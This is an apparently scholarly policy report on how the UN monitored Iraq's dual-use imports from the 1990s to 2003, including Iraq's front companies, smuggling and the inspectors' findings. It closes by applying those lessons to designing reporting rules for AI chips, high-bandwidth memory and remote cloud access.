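Inspectors obtained all this information years after the sales, and only where companies and governments were willing to help. Some governments did not want to disclose how much their companies had done for Iraq's weapons programmes. In October 1996, UNSCOM complained that it had not received answers to all its requests, particularly those about large deliveries of precursors and munitions. In January 1999, it was still waiting for several governments to reply.

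These cases are the best argument for requiring suppliers' governments to report sales before shipment. If similar rules had existed in the 1980s, UNSCOM might have had the growth-media figures in 1991 without first having to find the packaging. But such reporting depends on the seller knowing that the customer is in Iraq, and the companies that sold the gyroscopes may not have known.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

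The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, could read captured files and question officials who no longer had to protect Saddam Hussein's government. It described Iraq's purchasing networks in *MIC Front Companies*, whose title refers to the Military Industrialization Commission, which ran the country's arms industry.

The group found that Iraq was expanding its covert purchasing while the mechanism was operating. In 1997, Saddam approved a proposal for the Iraqi Intelligence Service to find new ways to acquire foreign goods, technology and technical help. The service had officers in most Iraqi embassies in the countries through which it imported restricted goods. In 1998, after a general order from Saddam, it moved this work to its foreign intelligence directorate, which had better connections abroad.

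The Military Industrialization Commission also used front companies, many of which it had created in 1991 to get around sanctions. The most important, Al-Basha'ir, traded in ordinary goods such as food and building materials to cover its other business. For an illicit purchase, its trustees prepared one set of papers for the real goods and another that disguised them, for example by describing tank parts as air-conditioning systems. If a company did this with a listed item, a form based on the false papers would be worthless, and possibly nobody would file one.

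These findings make Iraq's explanation of the local market less convincing. The survey group counted more than 230 front companies in Iraq and abroad, many of which handled a single transaction and then disappeared. Some private firms competed for government contracts, while others may have had no choice but to work for the government. A Baghdad dealer selling a foreign machine could therefore have been an ordinary trader or a buyer for the state. An inspector would have needed the dealer's bank records and orders to tell which.

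The survey group described several transactions that overlap with the mechanism's working years or came shortly before them.

In February 1994, Iraq renewed its dealings with a Romanian firm, Aerofina, to obtain missile parts and assistance with guidance problems. The two sides had reportedly signed several contracts by August. UNSCOM learned of them from documents it acquired after Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995. It then ran an undercover operation called Tea Cup until 1998, and filmed Iraqi buyers negotiating with Romanians for prohibited gyroscopes. The Romanian government acknowledged in 1998 that Aerofina had sold Iraq weapons parts in 1994 through an intermediary in Jordan.

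**Bulgarian missile materials.** In 1998, Bulgarian companies signed contracts to supply Iraq with ammonium perchlorate, aluminium powder, carbon fibre, phenolic resin and machine tools. The first two make up most of a modern solid rocket propellant. Iraqi documents gave the end use as the Al Fat'h ballistic missile. The arms embargo covered supplies even for Iraq's permitted missiles, and the contracts do not prove that Iraq was working on a missile of prohibited range. The survey group recorded the contracts but did not establish when, or whether, each item arrived in 1998.

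Between 1992 and 1998, the Military Industrialization Commission brought active ingredients for chemical products into Iraq under false bills of lading, the documents that describe a cargo and its destination. It turned some into insecticides, probably malathion and parathion, and gave them to the Ministry of Agriculture. So Iraq was willing to smuggle even goods for civilian use. The survey group did not say how many shipments came after 1996 or whether the ingredients were on the notification lists.

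At various times between 1993 and 2003, Iraq's state importer of medicines passed dual-use chemicals and growth media to the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam's government. The Iraq Survey Group found little evidence that the organization had acquired materials for weapons of mass destruction. But the transfers show that medical imports could move to a different user inside Iraq, which an inspector who checked only the importer's warehouse would have missed.

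A former Iraqi scientist said that in 1998 Iraq's atomic energy commission asked the Military Industrialization Commission to obtain computer cards worth $3.5 million. The survey group did not establish whether Iraq received them. The nuclear list covered many computers, but whether it covered these cards would have depended on their specifications.

Only the Romanian case shows how UNSCOM uncovered a transaction at the time: UNSCOM used a defector's documents and hidden cameras. For the other cases, the survey group relied on what it learned after 2003. UNSCOM may have known more than it published, since it kept much of its information about Iraq's suppliers confidential.

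The survey group also named seven countries whose companies became willing to trade illicitly with Iraq between 1996 and 1998: Syria, Turkey, South Korea, China, France, Yugoslavia and Bulgaria. This suggests that the network was growing, but most of the deals the group described for these countries date from 1998 or later. Much of the earlier trade was also unrelated to the mechanism. In 1997, for instance, Iraqi officials arranged to buy 150,000 metres of fireproof cloth for military clothing from a Turkish company, and Iraq paid in oil.

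### Why the survey group's evidence does not settle the matter

The Iraq Survey Group's *Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions* lists purchases and attempted purchases that could have supported chemical, biological or nuclear weapons work. It includes a $5,000 purchase of laboratory reagents in 1995 and many transactions from 1999 onward, but dates none to 1996, 1997 or 1998.

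The gap fits UNMOVIC's favourable conclusion. With inspectors in the country, Iraq may have avoided buying such goods illicitly, or may have bought them openly and filed the forms. But the gap could also exist because Iraq had more money to spend in later years, or because recent documents were more likely to survive until 2003. The list also omits the Bulgarian missile materials, because the survey group dealt with missile goods elsewhere.

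Even the listed transactions were not necessarily violations. The Iraq Survey Group acknowledged that it often lacked the full technical specifications and did not know whether the UN had approved the exports, so it could not determine whether they had breached sanctions. It regarded that question as outside its task. Answering it would have required comparing the captured contracts with the Joint Unit's forms and the 661 Committee's records.

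Investigators could estimate how often the system missed a purchase by checking every listed item in Iraq's 1997 contracts for a matching form. This would be the best available test of the mechanism, but they would still need to confirm that the goods had arrived, and they could miss cash deals that left no contract. Neither UNMOVIC nor the survey group published such a comparison.

### The Amorim panel's assessment

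After the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the Security Council asked a panel of experts how to restart the monitoring. Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, chaired the panel. Its 20 other members included UNSCOM and IAEA officials, so it was not fully independent. One member, Charles Duelfer, later led the Iraq Survey Group.

The panel finished its report on 27 March 1999. It concluded that the import mechanism should remain "a critical component" of a stronger monitoring system but needed strengthening. The panel wanted inspectors to rely more on information from suppliers if Iraq's trade grew, and it wanted the UN to revise the 1995 lists of dual-use goods.

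The monitoring was weak partly because of how UNSCOM had organised its work. UNSCOM had expected Iraq to disclose its old weapons programmes fully before long-term monitoring began. According to the UN Security Council document, it therefore left the search for hidden weapons to separate disarmament inspections and did not design the monitoring for that purpose. The panel considered this division unnecessary and wanted the nuclear, chemical, biological, missile and import specialists to compare their information regularly.

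This would have made import data more useful. A missile inspector might recognise the name of a trading company that the import group knew only as a seller of laboratory equipment. Someone who saw both files could ask what else the company had bought.

The panel also recommended regular inspections of military sites. It suggested regional bases or aircraft to shorten inspectors' journeys, which gave distant factories hours of warning. It wanted stricter procedures for protecting the information governments shared, so that they would share more.

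It gave no figures for how many forms matched or how many purchases were missed, so its support for the mechanism rested on expert judgement. It said that complete verification might be impossible and left the Security Council to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate.

Better information from suppliers would have helped most with sales like those of the growth media, where a company knew its customer, and less when a Baghdad dealer bought from a wholesaler abroad. For those purchases, two other measures the panel wanted were more promising: national legislation in Iraq, which could make private dealers report their imports, and unobstructed access for inspectors to the places where the goods ended up.

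## Iraq's imports without inspectors and on their return, 1999 to 2003

The Security Council took almost nine months to act on the Amorim panel's advice. In December 1999 it voted, with four members abstaining, to create UNMOVIC, and the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix became its executive chairman. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) told the Council that Iraq had refused all inspections for nearly three years and accepted them only in September 2002, after appeals from Arab states and pressure from the United States and others. His inspectors began work on 27 November 2002.

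For almost four years, the import mechanism consisted only of paperwork. Supplier governments kept sending their forms to New York. Iraq continued to fill in its own forms but did not send them, and no inspector checked the goods.

These years come closest to a test of notification alone, though companies still needed approval for their sales and the UN still held the money from Iraq's legal oil exports. Under oil-for-food, independent agents at Iraq's entry points also confirmed that goods had arrived so that suppliers could be paid, but they were not responsible for tracking a pump or a fermenter to the factory that used it.

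With no forms coming from Iraq, the suppliers' forms also became less useful, because a missing Iraqi form no longer pointed to a concealed purchase.

### The missile engines

Iraq's best-known unreported purchase in these years was engines for the Volga (SA-2), an anti-aircraft missile it was permitted to have. The arms embargo barred Iraq from importing the engines, and in November 1997 UNSCOM had also forbidden it to put engines from certain anti-aircraft missiles into ballistic missiles.

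According to UNMOVIC, Iraq imported at least 380 of the engines between 1999 and 2002. It wanted them for the Al Samoud 2, a ballistic missile that flew up to 183 kilometres in tests, exceeding the 150-kilometre limit. In February 2003 a panel of international experts judged that every version of the missile could exceed the limit, and UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles.

The Iraq Survey Group traced many of the engines to Poland. Ewex, a front company there, used scrap dealers to collect engines from yards where the Polish military's property agency disposed of old missiles. One of its founders was an Iraqi doctoral student with links to Iraqi intelligence. Iraq signed four contracts between January 2001 and August 2002 and paid about $1.3 million for 96 engines, or some $13,000 each. Many arrived damaged. The shipments went through Syria, and Iraq arranged a second route through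 Jordan in case they were stopped.

The counts differ. The survey group estimated that about 280 engines came from Poland, while one Iraqi official remembered about 200. UNMOVIC's figure of 380 covers all countries, so it could also be right. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003), a summary based on UNMOVIC's reports, lists 5 engines destroyed and 326 still to be destroyed, which leaves nearly 50 of the 380 unexplained.

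A notification system had little chance of catching this purchase. The Polish agency was getting rid of scrap and may not have known where the engines would go. Ewex knew, but to notify anyone it would have had to report its own crime. Inspectors would have had a better chance, because hundreds of rocket engines are hard to hide at a missile factory that receives regular visits.

Iraq told UNMOVIC that it had imported engines, in declarations it made just before or just after inspections resumed. It may have done so because it expected inspectors to visit the factory, although it was also under threat of war. Smuggling continued after the inspectors returned. Blix reported that Iraq had brought in missile-related goods as late as December 2002.

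### Guidance equipment and civilian goods

The state trading company that bought the engines also bought parts and machinery for making and testing missile guidance systems. UNMOVIC listed fibre-optic and laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and satellite-positioning equipment, supplied under a contract with two foreign companies that it did not name.

The survey group described similar deals. A company active in Russia and Belarus signed contracts to build Iraq a plant for making and testing guidance systems, and a Chinese firm sold it 10 to 20 gyroscopes in 2001. Iraq also declared recent imports of propellant chemicals. Blix told the Council that it was still unclear whether the chemicals and the guidance and test equipment were for prohibited missiles, but that their import was certainly illegal.

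Iraq also bought dual-use chemical and biological goods without UN authorisation, including corrosion-resistant process equipment and DNA sequencers. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had used these goods for permitted purposes, and Iraq declared most of them in October 2002.

Neither UNMOVIC nor the survey group explained why a DNA sequencer for a legitimate laboratory was smuggled, but Iraq's atomic energy commission did explain a similar purchase. It said it bought machine tools through the arms industry because foreign suppliers were reluctant to sell to it. An unreported purchase is therefore weaker evidence of a weapons programme than the mechanism's presumption of guilt implied.

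### State companies, private traders and the road through Syria

By then, Iraq had rebuilt its purchasing network around the Military Industrialization Commission. *MIC Front Companies* describes the usual procedure. A factory wrote a request for bids, and a committee of seven picked a supplier by price and reputation. The factory then passed the contract to one of the commission's trading companies, which made the purchase. For specialised goods, the request went to a foreign firm's agents in Iraq or Jordan instead of to the firm itself.

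Al-Basha'ir was still the largest of these trading companies. ARMOS, which the commission founded with a Russian general in 1998, did about a twentieth as much business, but it handled the Polish engines.

Private Iraqi traders also took part, and the "local market" that inspectors had noticed before 1999 became the usual way to buy. UNMOVIC found that some state companies owned shares in foreign trading firms or worked closely with private Iraqi firms. The engines passed through a state company, a private Iraqi company and a foreign one. Each company in the chain made it harder to tell who had imported the goods and should therefore have reported them.

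Most of the illicit trade came through Syria. According to the survey group, Iraqi and Syrian officials secretly agreed in 1999 that Syria would change shipping documents to make military equipment look civilian, and would name its own defence ministry as the end user. A Syrian company, SES International, carried goods from Belarus to Iraq for 10 per cent of the contract price.

This arrangement defeated the mechanism's rule on transit, which relied on governments to report listed goods once they learned their real destination. If the survey group's account is right, Syrian officials knew the destination and were paid to help conceal it.

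Even accurate reports were of little use when nobody followed them up. A former Iraqi diplomat told the survey group that embassy staff had smuggled radar jammers and small missile parts on weekly charter flights from Moscow through Damascus. The UN had been told about the flights, but some landed without an inspection.

Supplier governments that discovered a violation could be slow to end it. In 2001 India began investigating NEC Engineering, which designed and built a plant in Iraq for ammonium perchlorate, a propellant ingredient. NEC kept selling to Iraq during the investigation, and in August 2002 it was considering putting another company's name on its contracts.

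### What Iraq disclosed in October 2002

Shortly before the inspectors returned, Iraq gave UNMOVIC four years of overdue half-yearly declarations and the notification forms it had been preparing since 1999. Inspectors then had reports from both Iraq and the exporting countries for the same years, but UNMOVIC's later accounts of Iraqi procurement do not give the number that matched.

The forms were also less reliable than forms sent on time, because Iraq had kept them for up to four years and could have altered or removed any of them before handing them over.

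The survey group found that Iraq's atomic energy commission had filled in UN forms for eight computer-controlled, three-axis machine tools. An employee said nobody had bought more capable five- or six-axis machines because that would have "broken sanctions". But the survey group thought Al-Basha'ir had probably also bought precision machinery for the commission through a separate, classified channel.

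Iraq's declarations were weakest on where goods had come from. UNMOVIC's working document *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (March 2003) counted almost 500 imports in the missile field, about 70 in the chemical field and about 40 in the biological field for which Iraq had not properly identified the supplier. Many entries gave the source only as the "local market" or "Iraq", although the goods, including gyroscopes and laboratory equipment, were plainly foreign. Inspections confirmed that most of the "local market" goods were foreign-made and had bypassed the import mechanism.

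UNMOVIC had mentioned only "several" purchases outside the mechanism from 1996 to 1998. The contrast suggests that Iraq evaded the mechanism far more after the inspectors left. The size of the increase can't be determined from this comparison, because Iraq's trade had also grown and UNMOVIC was now reviewing four years of declarations instead of recording what inspectors happened to notice.

UNMOVIC asked Iraq for the name and address of every supplier, bank and intermediary involved. It also pressed for the national legislation Iraq had been promising since the 1990s. On 14 February 2003 Iraq issued a presidential decree that barred private companies and citizens from making or importing weapons of mass destruction. UNMOVIC judged in its *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003) that the decree was not enough on its own. When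 the inspectors left on 18 March, after 731 inspections at 411 sites, most of their questions about suppliers were still open.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2000 and 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. Each tube was 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. In mid-2001, Jordanian authorities stopped a shipment from China.

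The nuclear list covered such tubes because they can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. Iraq had no permission to buy them, so the order broke the rules whether or not Iraq meant to use them to enrich uranium.

The US Central Intelligence Agency thought Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme. Its analysts argued that Iraq was paying too much and demanding too much precision for the tubes to be meant for cheap artillery rockets. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the tubes to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 as evidence of a nuclear programme, though he acknowledged that experts disagreed.

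Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy were among those who disagreed that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. A centrifuge rotor has to be light, and the tubes' walls were about three times too thick. Iraq's centrifuge design from before 1991 had used a wider rotor made of other materials. Iraq said it needed the tubes for an 81-millimetre rocket copied from an Italian model. It had used tubes of the same alloy and diameter for that rocket before.

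The IAEA could investigate this where the rockets were made. Its inspectors visited production and storage sites, took samples and interviewed staff. They also collected design papers, purchase records and minutes of the committees that had set the specifications. These documents showed why Iraqi engineers had kept changing the tolerances, which had been one of the main reasons for suspicion.

On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way (IAEA 2003). After the invasion, the survey group also concluded that the rocket programme best explained the purchase.

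Investigators knew the tubes' alloy, dimensions and buyer, which is as much as they would have learned from a good notification, yet American experts disagreed for more than a year about what the tubes were for. An honest buyer would also have written on the form that they were for rockets, but a dishonest buyer would have written the same. The inspectors could settle the technical question because they had access to the factory and its records. The political dispute continued after they gave their answer, and the war began less than two weeks later.

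### Reviewing contracts under the Goods Review List

In May 2002, while the inspectors were still away, the Security Council changed how the UN approved sales to Iraq. Until then, members of the 661 Committee could put contracts on hold, and they had delayed many. Resolution 1409 let most civilian goods through and required closer review only for goods on the new Goods Review List. The list covered the import mechanism's dual-use items, as well as goods that could strengthen Iraq's conventional forces.

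The Office of the Iraq Programme's *Compendium of Procedures for the Processing of Applications* sets out the steps as they stood from December 2002. Suppose the fertiliser plant had ordered its 2,000-litre reactor then:

1. The manufacturer's government sent an application with full technical specifications to the Office of the Iraq Programme, which had ten working days to register it.
2. UNMOVIC and the IAEA had ten working days to decide whether the reactor was on the list. If it had been military equipment, they would have ruled it out at this stage.
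3. The manufacturer's government had ten working days to ask for a second look and supply new technical information.
4. The 661 Committee had ten working days to approve the sale, approve it with conditions, refuse it or ask for more information.

Reviewing an application took up to 40 working days, about eight weeks, if there were no further questions. If the inspectors or the Committee did not act in time, the application counted as approved. The deadlines kept officials from blocking a sale by doing nothing, but they also meant that an overworked office could let a sale through by accident.

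| | Notification under resolution 1051 | Goods Review List |
|---|---|---|
| What the exporter's government sent | A report of a planned sale | A request to allow a sale, with the contract |
| Could the UN stop the sale? | No, for dual-use goods | Yes |
| What Iraq had to file | Its own form for each import | No separate form for each review |
| The exporter's reason to comply | National law, if its government had passed one | Payment from the UN-controlled oil account |

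The review's great advantage was that payment depended on it. An exporter could collect money from the oil account only with an approval letter and proof that the goods had reached Iraq. This gave an honest company a commercial reason to submit its contract, whereas a notification brought it only paperwork.

In December 2002 the Council also added a check on quantities. The Office of the Iraq Programme was to work out Iraq's normal civilian use of certain goods, such as growth media, some pesticides and atropine, a medicine that also treats nerve-gas poisoning. The Office could approve orders within that amount, and larger ones went to the Committee. Buyers who went through the UN could no longer build up a stockpile through many small, harmless-looking orders.

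The main weakness was that the review covered only submitted contracts, and Iraq paid for its smuggled goods with other money. The engines were arriving through Syria while UN experts were reading contracts for trucks and pesticides. Prior approval gave the UN more power over honest trade than notification did, but it was no better at finding a sale that both sides were hiding.

### Did the controls work?

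The system arguably failed as soon as the inspectors left. Iraq imported hundreds of engines for a missile that exceeded the permitted range, and its later declarations did not make clear who had supplied about 600 imports. UNMOVIC concluded only that the mechanism's effectiveness "was diminished" without inspections, which greatly understates the problem for missile goods.

George Lopez and David Cortright, two American scholars of sanctions, argued in a 2004 article, *Containing Iraq*, that containment had worked, even though many people at the time thought it was collapsing. In their view, sanctions had denied Iraq the money and imports it needed to rebuild its forces, and had pressed it into accepting inspections.

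Investigators' findings inside Iraq support much of this. Blix (2003) reported in June, in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, that UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed programmes of weapons of mass destruction. The survey group later found no stockpiles. UNMOVIC's March document described only modest growth in the chemical and biological industries and no significant new chemical plants.

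Some evidence also suggests that import controls held Iraq back. Iraq told UNMOVIC that it had given up converting a training jet into a pilotless aircraft because it could not get the foreign equipment, a claim UNMOVIC had yet to verify. Iraq signed contracts with Belarus for an advanced air-defence system, but the two sides found no way to deliver such a large system undetected. North Korea agreed to supply missile parts but then backed out.

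Iraq may have had no weapons because it decided not to rebuild them, rather than because the controls prevented it. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to preserve the ability to restart his programmes but made ending sanctions his priority. If so, sanctions worked partly by giving him a reason to wait, which import forms could not have done.

The missile programme does not fit either interpretation neatly. Iraq was allowed to have short-range missiles, so it had a legal programme in which it could use smuggled parts. It also repaired equipment that UNSCOM had destroyed, including chambers for casting large rocket motors, and import controls could do little to stop repairs made inside Iraq.

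Neither UNMOVIC nor the survey group named any purchase between 1999 and 2002 that a supplier's notification form had exposed. The forms gave inspectors a record of legal trade to work from when they returned, and may have discouraged some exporters, but there is no evidence that notification had a larger effect.

UN control of oil revenue probably mattered more, because an army is expensive to rebuild. Some money still escaped that control. Belarusian companies paid kickbacks on oil-for-food contracts, and a former Iraqi official said that a bank in Belarus held this money to finance later smuggling. The survey group put Iraq's payments for illicit trade with Belarus at nearly $114 million. At the price in the Polish contract, 380 engines would have cost about $5 million, which Iraq could easily afford. Financial control could therefore limit Iraq's total purchases without preventing small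 but important ones.

Sanctions, oil controls and supplier notifications stayed in place after the inspectors left in December 1998, but evasion then seems to have grown sharply. This suggests that inspections were the part of the system that had limited evasion. The comparison is rough, because Iraq's illicit income and its ties with Syria were growing over the same years.

### How the mechanism ended

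In May 2003, two months after the invasion, the Security Council lifted nearly all trade restrictions on Iraq in resolution 1483, keeping only the arms embargo. The resolution also wound up the oil-for-food programme and abolished the 661 Committee, so the UN abandoned the Goods Review List.

Resolution 1483 reaffirmed Iraq's duty to disarm. UNMOVIC took this to mean that the import mechanism's notification rules stayed in force after sanctions ended, until the Council decided otherwise. The drafters had planned the mechanism for this period, but UNMOVIC's inspectors never went back to Iraq to check the goods.

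In June 2007, resolution 1762 ended the Iraq mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA, the two organisations that had received the notifications. In December 2010, resolution 1957 lifted the 1991 weapons restrictions that the mechanism had been built to monitor.

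## Designing a reporting rule for AI chips and data-center equipment

A reporting rule for AI chips would need the same parts as the Iraq mechanism: a list of goods, parties that must report, a definition of a transfer and an office to receive the forms. To see what each choice would involve, suppose a company in Malaysia that rents cloud computing power to other businesses buys 100 servers, each containing eight Nvidia H100 chips.

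### From the factory to the data center

The 800 chips begin as parts from several companies. An AI chip joins a processor, called a logic die, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, a research group that follows the industry, the leading chips have the processor and memory side by side on a thin slice of silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates this assembly step, called advanced packaging, and also makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, mainly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the lithography machines needed to make the newest processors.

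Nvidia designs and sells the H100, but these suppliers manufacture it. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia accounts for about half of the AI chips sold and over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use.

After packaging and testing, the chips go to a server maker, which mounts eight of them in a machine with ordinary processors, network connections and power supplies. The Malaysian company buys the servers from the server maker or a distributor and installs them in its own building or in rented space. It can later sell, move or rent out the servers.

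### Which goods to list

AI chips are the obvious place to start. US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the H100 chip as its unit of computing power (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

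The US rules cover chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density test addresses the weakness that let a buyer of small reactor vessels stay under UNSCOM's 50-litre threshold. If a designer split a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 750 square millimetres in half, each half would have a TPP of only 3,000, but its density would still be 8, so the rules would still cover it. The designer would have to split the chip into at least four pieces to escape the rules, and the buyer would have to wire them together again.

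A rule that listed only loose chips would miss much of the trade, because data centers usually buy complete servers. The US rules of October 2022 covered servers through a general phrase about any other listed item that met the chip thresholds. A year later, regulators replaced that phrase with named entries in nine product categories (Federal Register, 2023). UNSCOM had made a similar change to its own lists in 1995. A report on a server should also include the serial number of every AI chip inside, because a dealer can remove the chips and leave the server in place.

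High-bandwidth memory is also worth listing. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* compares it to the supply of parts on an assembly line, because a processor without enough of it sits idle until data arrives. The memory is also specific to AI. According to Epoch AI, the four largest chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the supply by value in 2025.

The United States added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the country's controls on dual-use exports, still allows some trade. Its *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets companies from the United States and certain partner countries export memory without an individual licence if its bandwidth is below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre and they meet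 other conditions. AI Frontiers found that Chinese companies kept buying high-bandwidth memory through loopholes in the year after the controls began.

Reports on memory would also make a material balance possible. Suppose memory makers reported delivering 8 million stacks in a year, enough for 1 million chips with eight stacks each. If chip designers reported only 950,000 chips, they would have to explain whether the other 400,000 stacks were faulty, in storage or in undeclared chips. UNSCOM used the same reasoning with growth media, but it had to assemble the sales figures years after the sales.

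Other data-center equipment is less useful to list. Fast network switches help connect chips into a cluster, but ordinary data centers need them too. The 800 chips would draw about 0.8 megawatts at Epoch AI's figure of around 1,000 watts each, and a hospital or factory might buy transformers and chillers of that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises a similar doubt about tracking the raw materials for chips, which may not be specific enough to AI. Listing all this equipment would produce many forms about harmless trade.

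| Goods | How specific to AI | Workable reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | High | Report each chip by serial number |
| High-bandwidth memory | High | Report bulk deliveries to packaging plants |
| Complete servers | High, if they contain listed chips | Report the server and the serial numbers of its chips |
| Networking equipment | Mixed | Describe it when declaring the data center |
| Power and cooling equipment | Low | Describe it when declaring the data center |

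### How quickly thresholds age

The thresholds in current rules and proposals differ enormously because they serve different purposes. Converting them into H100s makes them easier to compare.

| Threshold | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| US control on a single chip | 4,800 | 0.3 |
| Upper limit for case-by-case review of chip exports to China, since January 2026 | 21,000 | 1.3 |
| Largest unmonitored cluster in the draft treaty | 253,184 | 16 |
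| Remote access from restricted countries, since November 2026 | 12,000,000 | about 758 |
| Certificate to the US government before a very large shipment, under a 2025 rule now rescinded | 253,000,000 | about 16,000 |

A fixed threshold covers more buyers as computing gets cheaper. An H100 cost $34,000 in 2022 and performed 17 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, according to Epoch AI. Computation per dollar therefore doubled about every 18 months. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so at the same pace a buyer could get equal computing power for $250,000 after 18 months and $125,000 after three years. A rule that at first applied only to companies would gradually reach university departments and small firms, much as the nuclear list's limit on computers came to cover ordinary office machines.

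Raising the threshold would keep the number of forms down, but better training methods may require officials to lower it just as cheaper hardware is bringing in more buyers. Scher and colleagues point out that developers get more capable models from the same amount of computation each year. A cluster that seems harmless when officials write the rule may therefore matter a few years later.

Thresholds also change for political reasons. The US government used to review exports of advanced AI chips to China with a presumption of denial. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The new TPP limit is more than four times the level at which US controls begin, and chips such as Nvidia's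 H200 fall below it. UNSCOM's revised lists, by comparison, stayed in use for six years.

A reporting rule could handle such changes if the forms recorded a chip's specifications as well as whether it exceeded a threshold. Officials could then search old records under a new limit. Exporters already have most of this information. Under the January rule, an applicant must state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, connection speed and peak power use. An independent US laboratory must also select a sample from the batch and test it. US regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, also require an application for AI chips to include a purchase order and the combined TPP of each item.

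### Who should report

Iraq was a single importer with many possible suppliers, whereas a few companies make nearly all AI chips and a much larger number of cloud companies, distributors and resellers buy them.

Inspectors in Iraq never knew how many suppliers had failed to report. With chips, an authority could ask TSMC how many processors it had made for Nvidia and the memory makers how many stacks they had delivered, then compare both answers with Nvidia's sales. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends keeping the supply chain concentrated partly because new chips are easier to track when they come from few sources. China's growing domestic chip industry weakens this advantage, because the Chinese government would also have to let outsiders see its chipmakers' production figures.

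It is harder to find out who has the chips later. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and nearly 3.4 million belonged to smaller known companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI worked from public information and had no power to demand records, so a mandatory register should do better. But even a complete list of owners would not show which building each chip was in, just as inspectors could not learn from the name of an Iraqi trading company which factory had the pump.

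For the Malaysian order, Nvidia could register the 800 serial numbers when the chips left the packaging plant. The server maker would confirm receiving the chips and report their sale, and the Malaysian company would report their arrival and the address of the data center. The buyer and seller would each have to file a form for every later sale. Serial numbers would work better than the Joint Unit's transaction numbers because they would stay with the chips after the original deal ended.

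*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such a system, with registration at the point of manufacture and links between the databases of customs services, cloud providers and chip sellers. It also suggests that companies that break the rules could lose access to firmware updates, design software, and even electricity or an internet connection, which would give them an incentive to comply that UNSCOM lacked. Withholding updates would be a more proportionate penalty for a missing form than cutting off a data center's power, which would also harm customers who had done nothing wrong.

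The weak point would be a resale that neither side reported. The register would still list the Malaysian company as the last owner, and officials could ask it to produce the chips. That would improve on the system in Iraq, where a purchase that both buyer and seller hid left no entry. But if the company had closed or existed only on paper, the register would give investigators little more than a starting point.

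### When the customer rents the chips

A Chinese company could use all 800 chips without importing any by renting them from the Malaysian company over the internet, training a model and downloading it. The Iraqi mechanism centred on goods that crossed a border. A chip register modelled on it would correctly show that the servers were in Malaysia but would contain nothing about their main user.

US law had the same gap for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center abroad could therefore rent chips to a company even when shipping them to that company would have required a licence.

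The United States narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026 with a new rule, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The limit applies to a single data center or to several that work together over a network. The rule also applies to later changes of use. If the Malaysian company bought the chips for local customers and then rented all 800 to a Chinese firm, it would be providing 12.7 million TPP and would need its own licence.

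If the company rented out only 750, the total would be 11.9 million, under the limit. A Chinese firm could apparently also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centers, 7,000 in all, without any center crossing the limit. Training one model across distant sites is harder than training it in one building, but the firm could run a separate project at each site. A licensing rule applied to each data center separately would not cover these rentals, but an office that received reports of smaller rentals from all ten operators could add them up.

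The duty also depends on knowledge, as the Iraqi rule on goods in transit did. To limit this weakness, the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to suggest products or posts. To apply the exemption, a data center has to know what its customer is doing with the chips as well as who the customer is.

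Operators that already supplied such customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements could be challenged. The rule is too new for there to be evidence on compliance.

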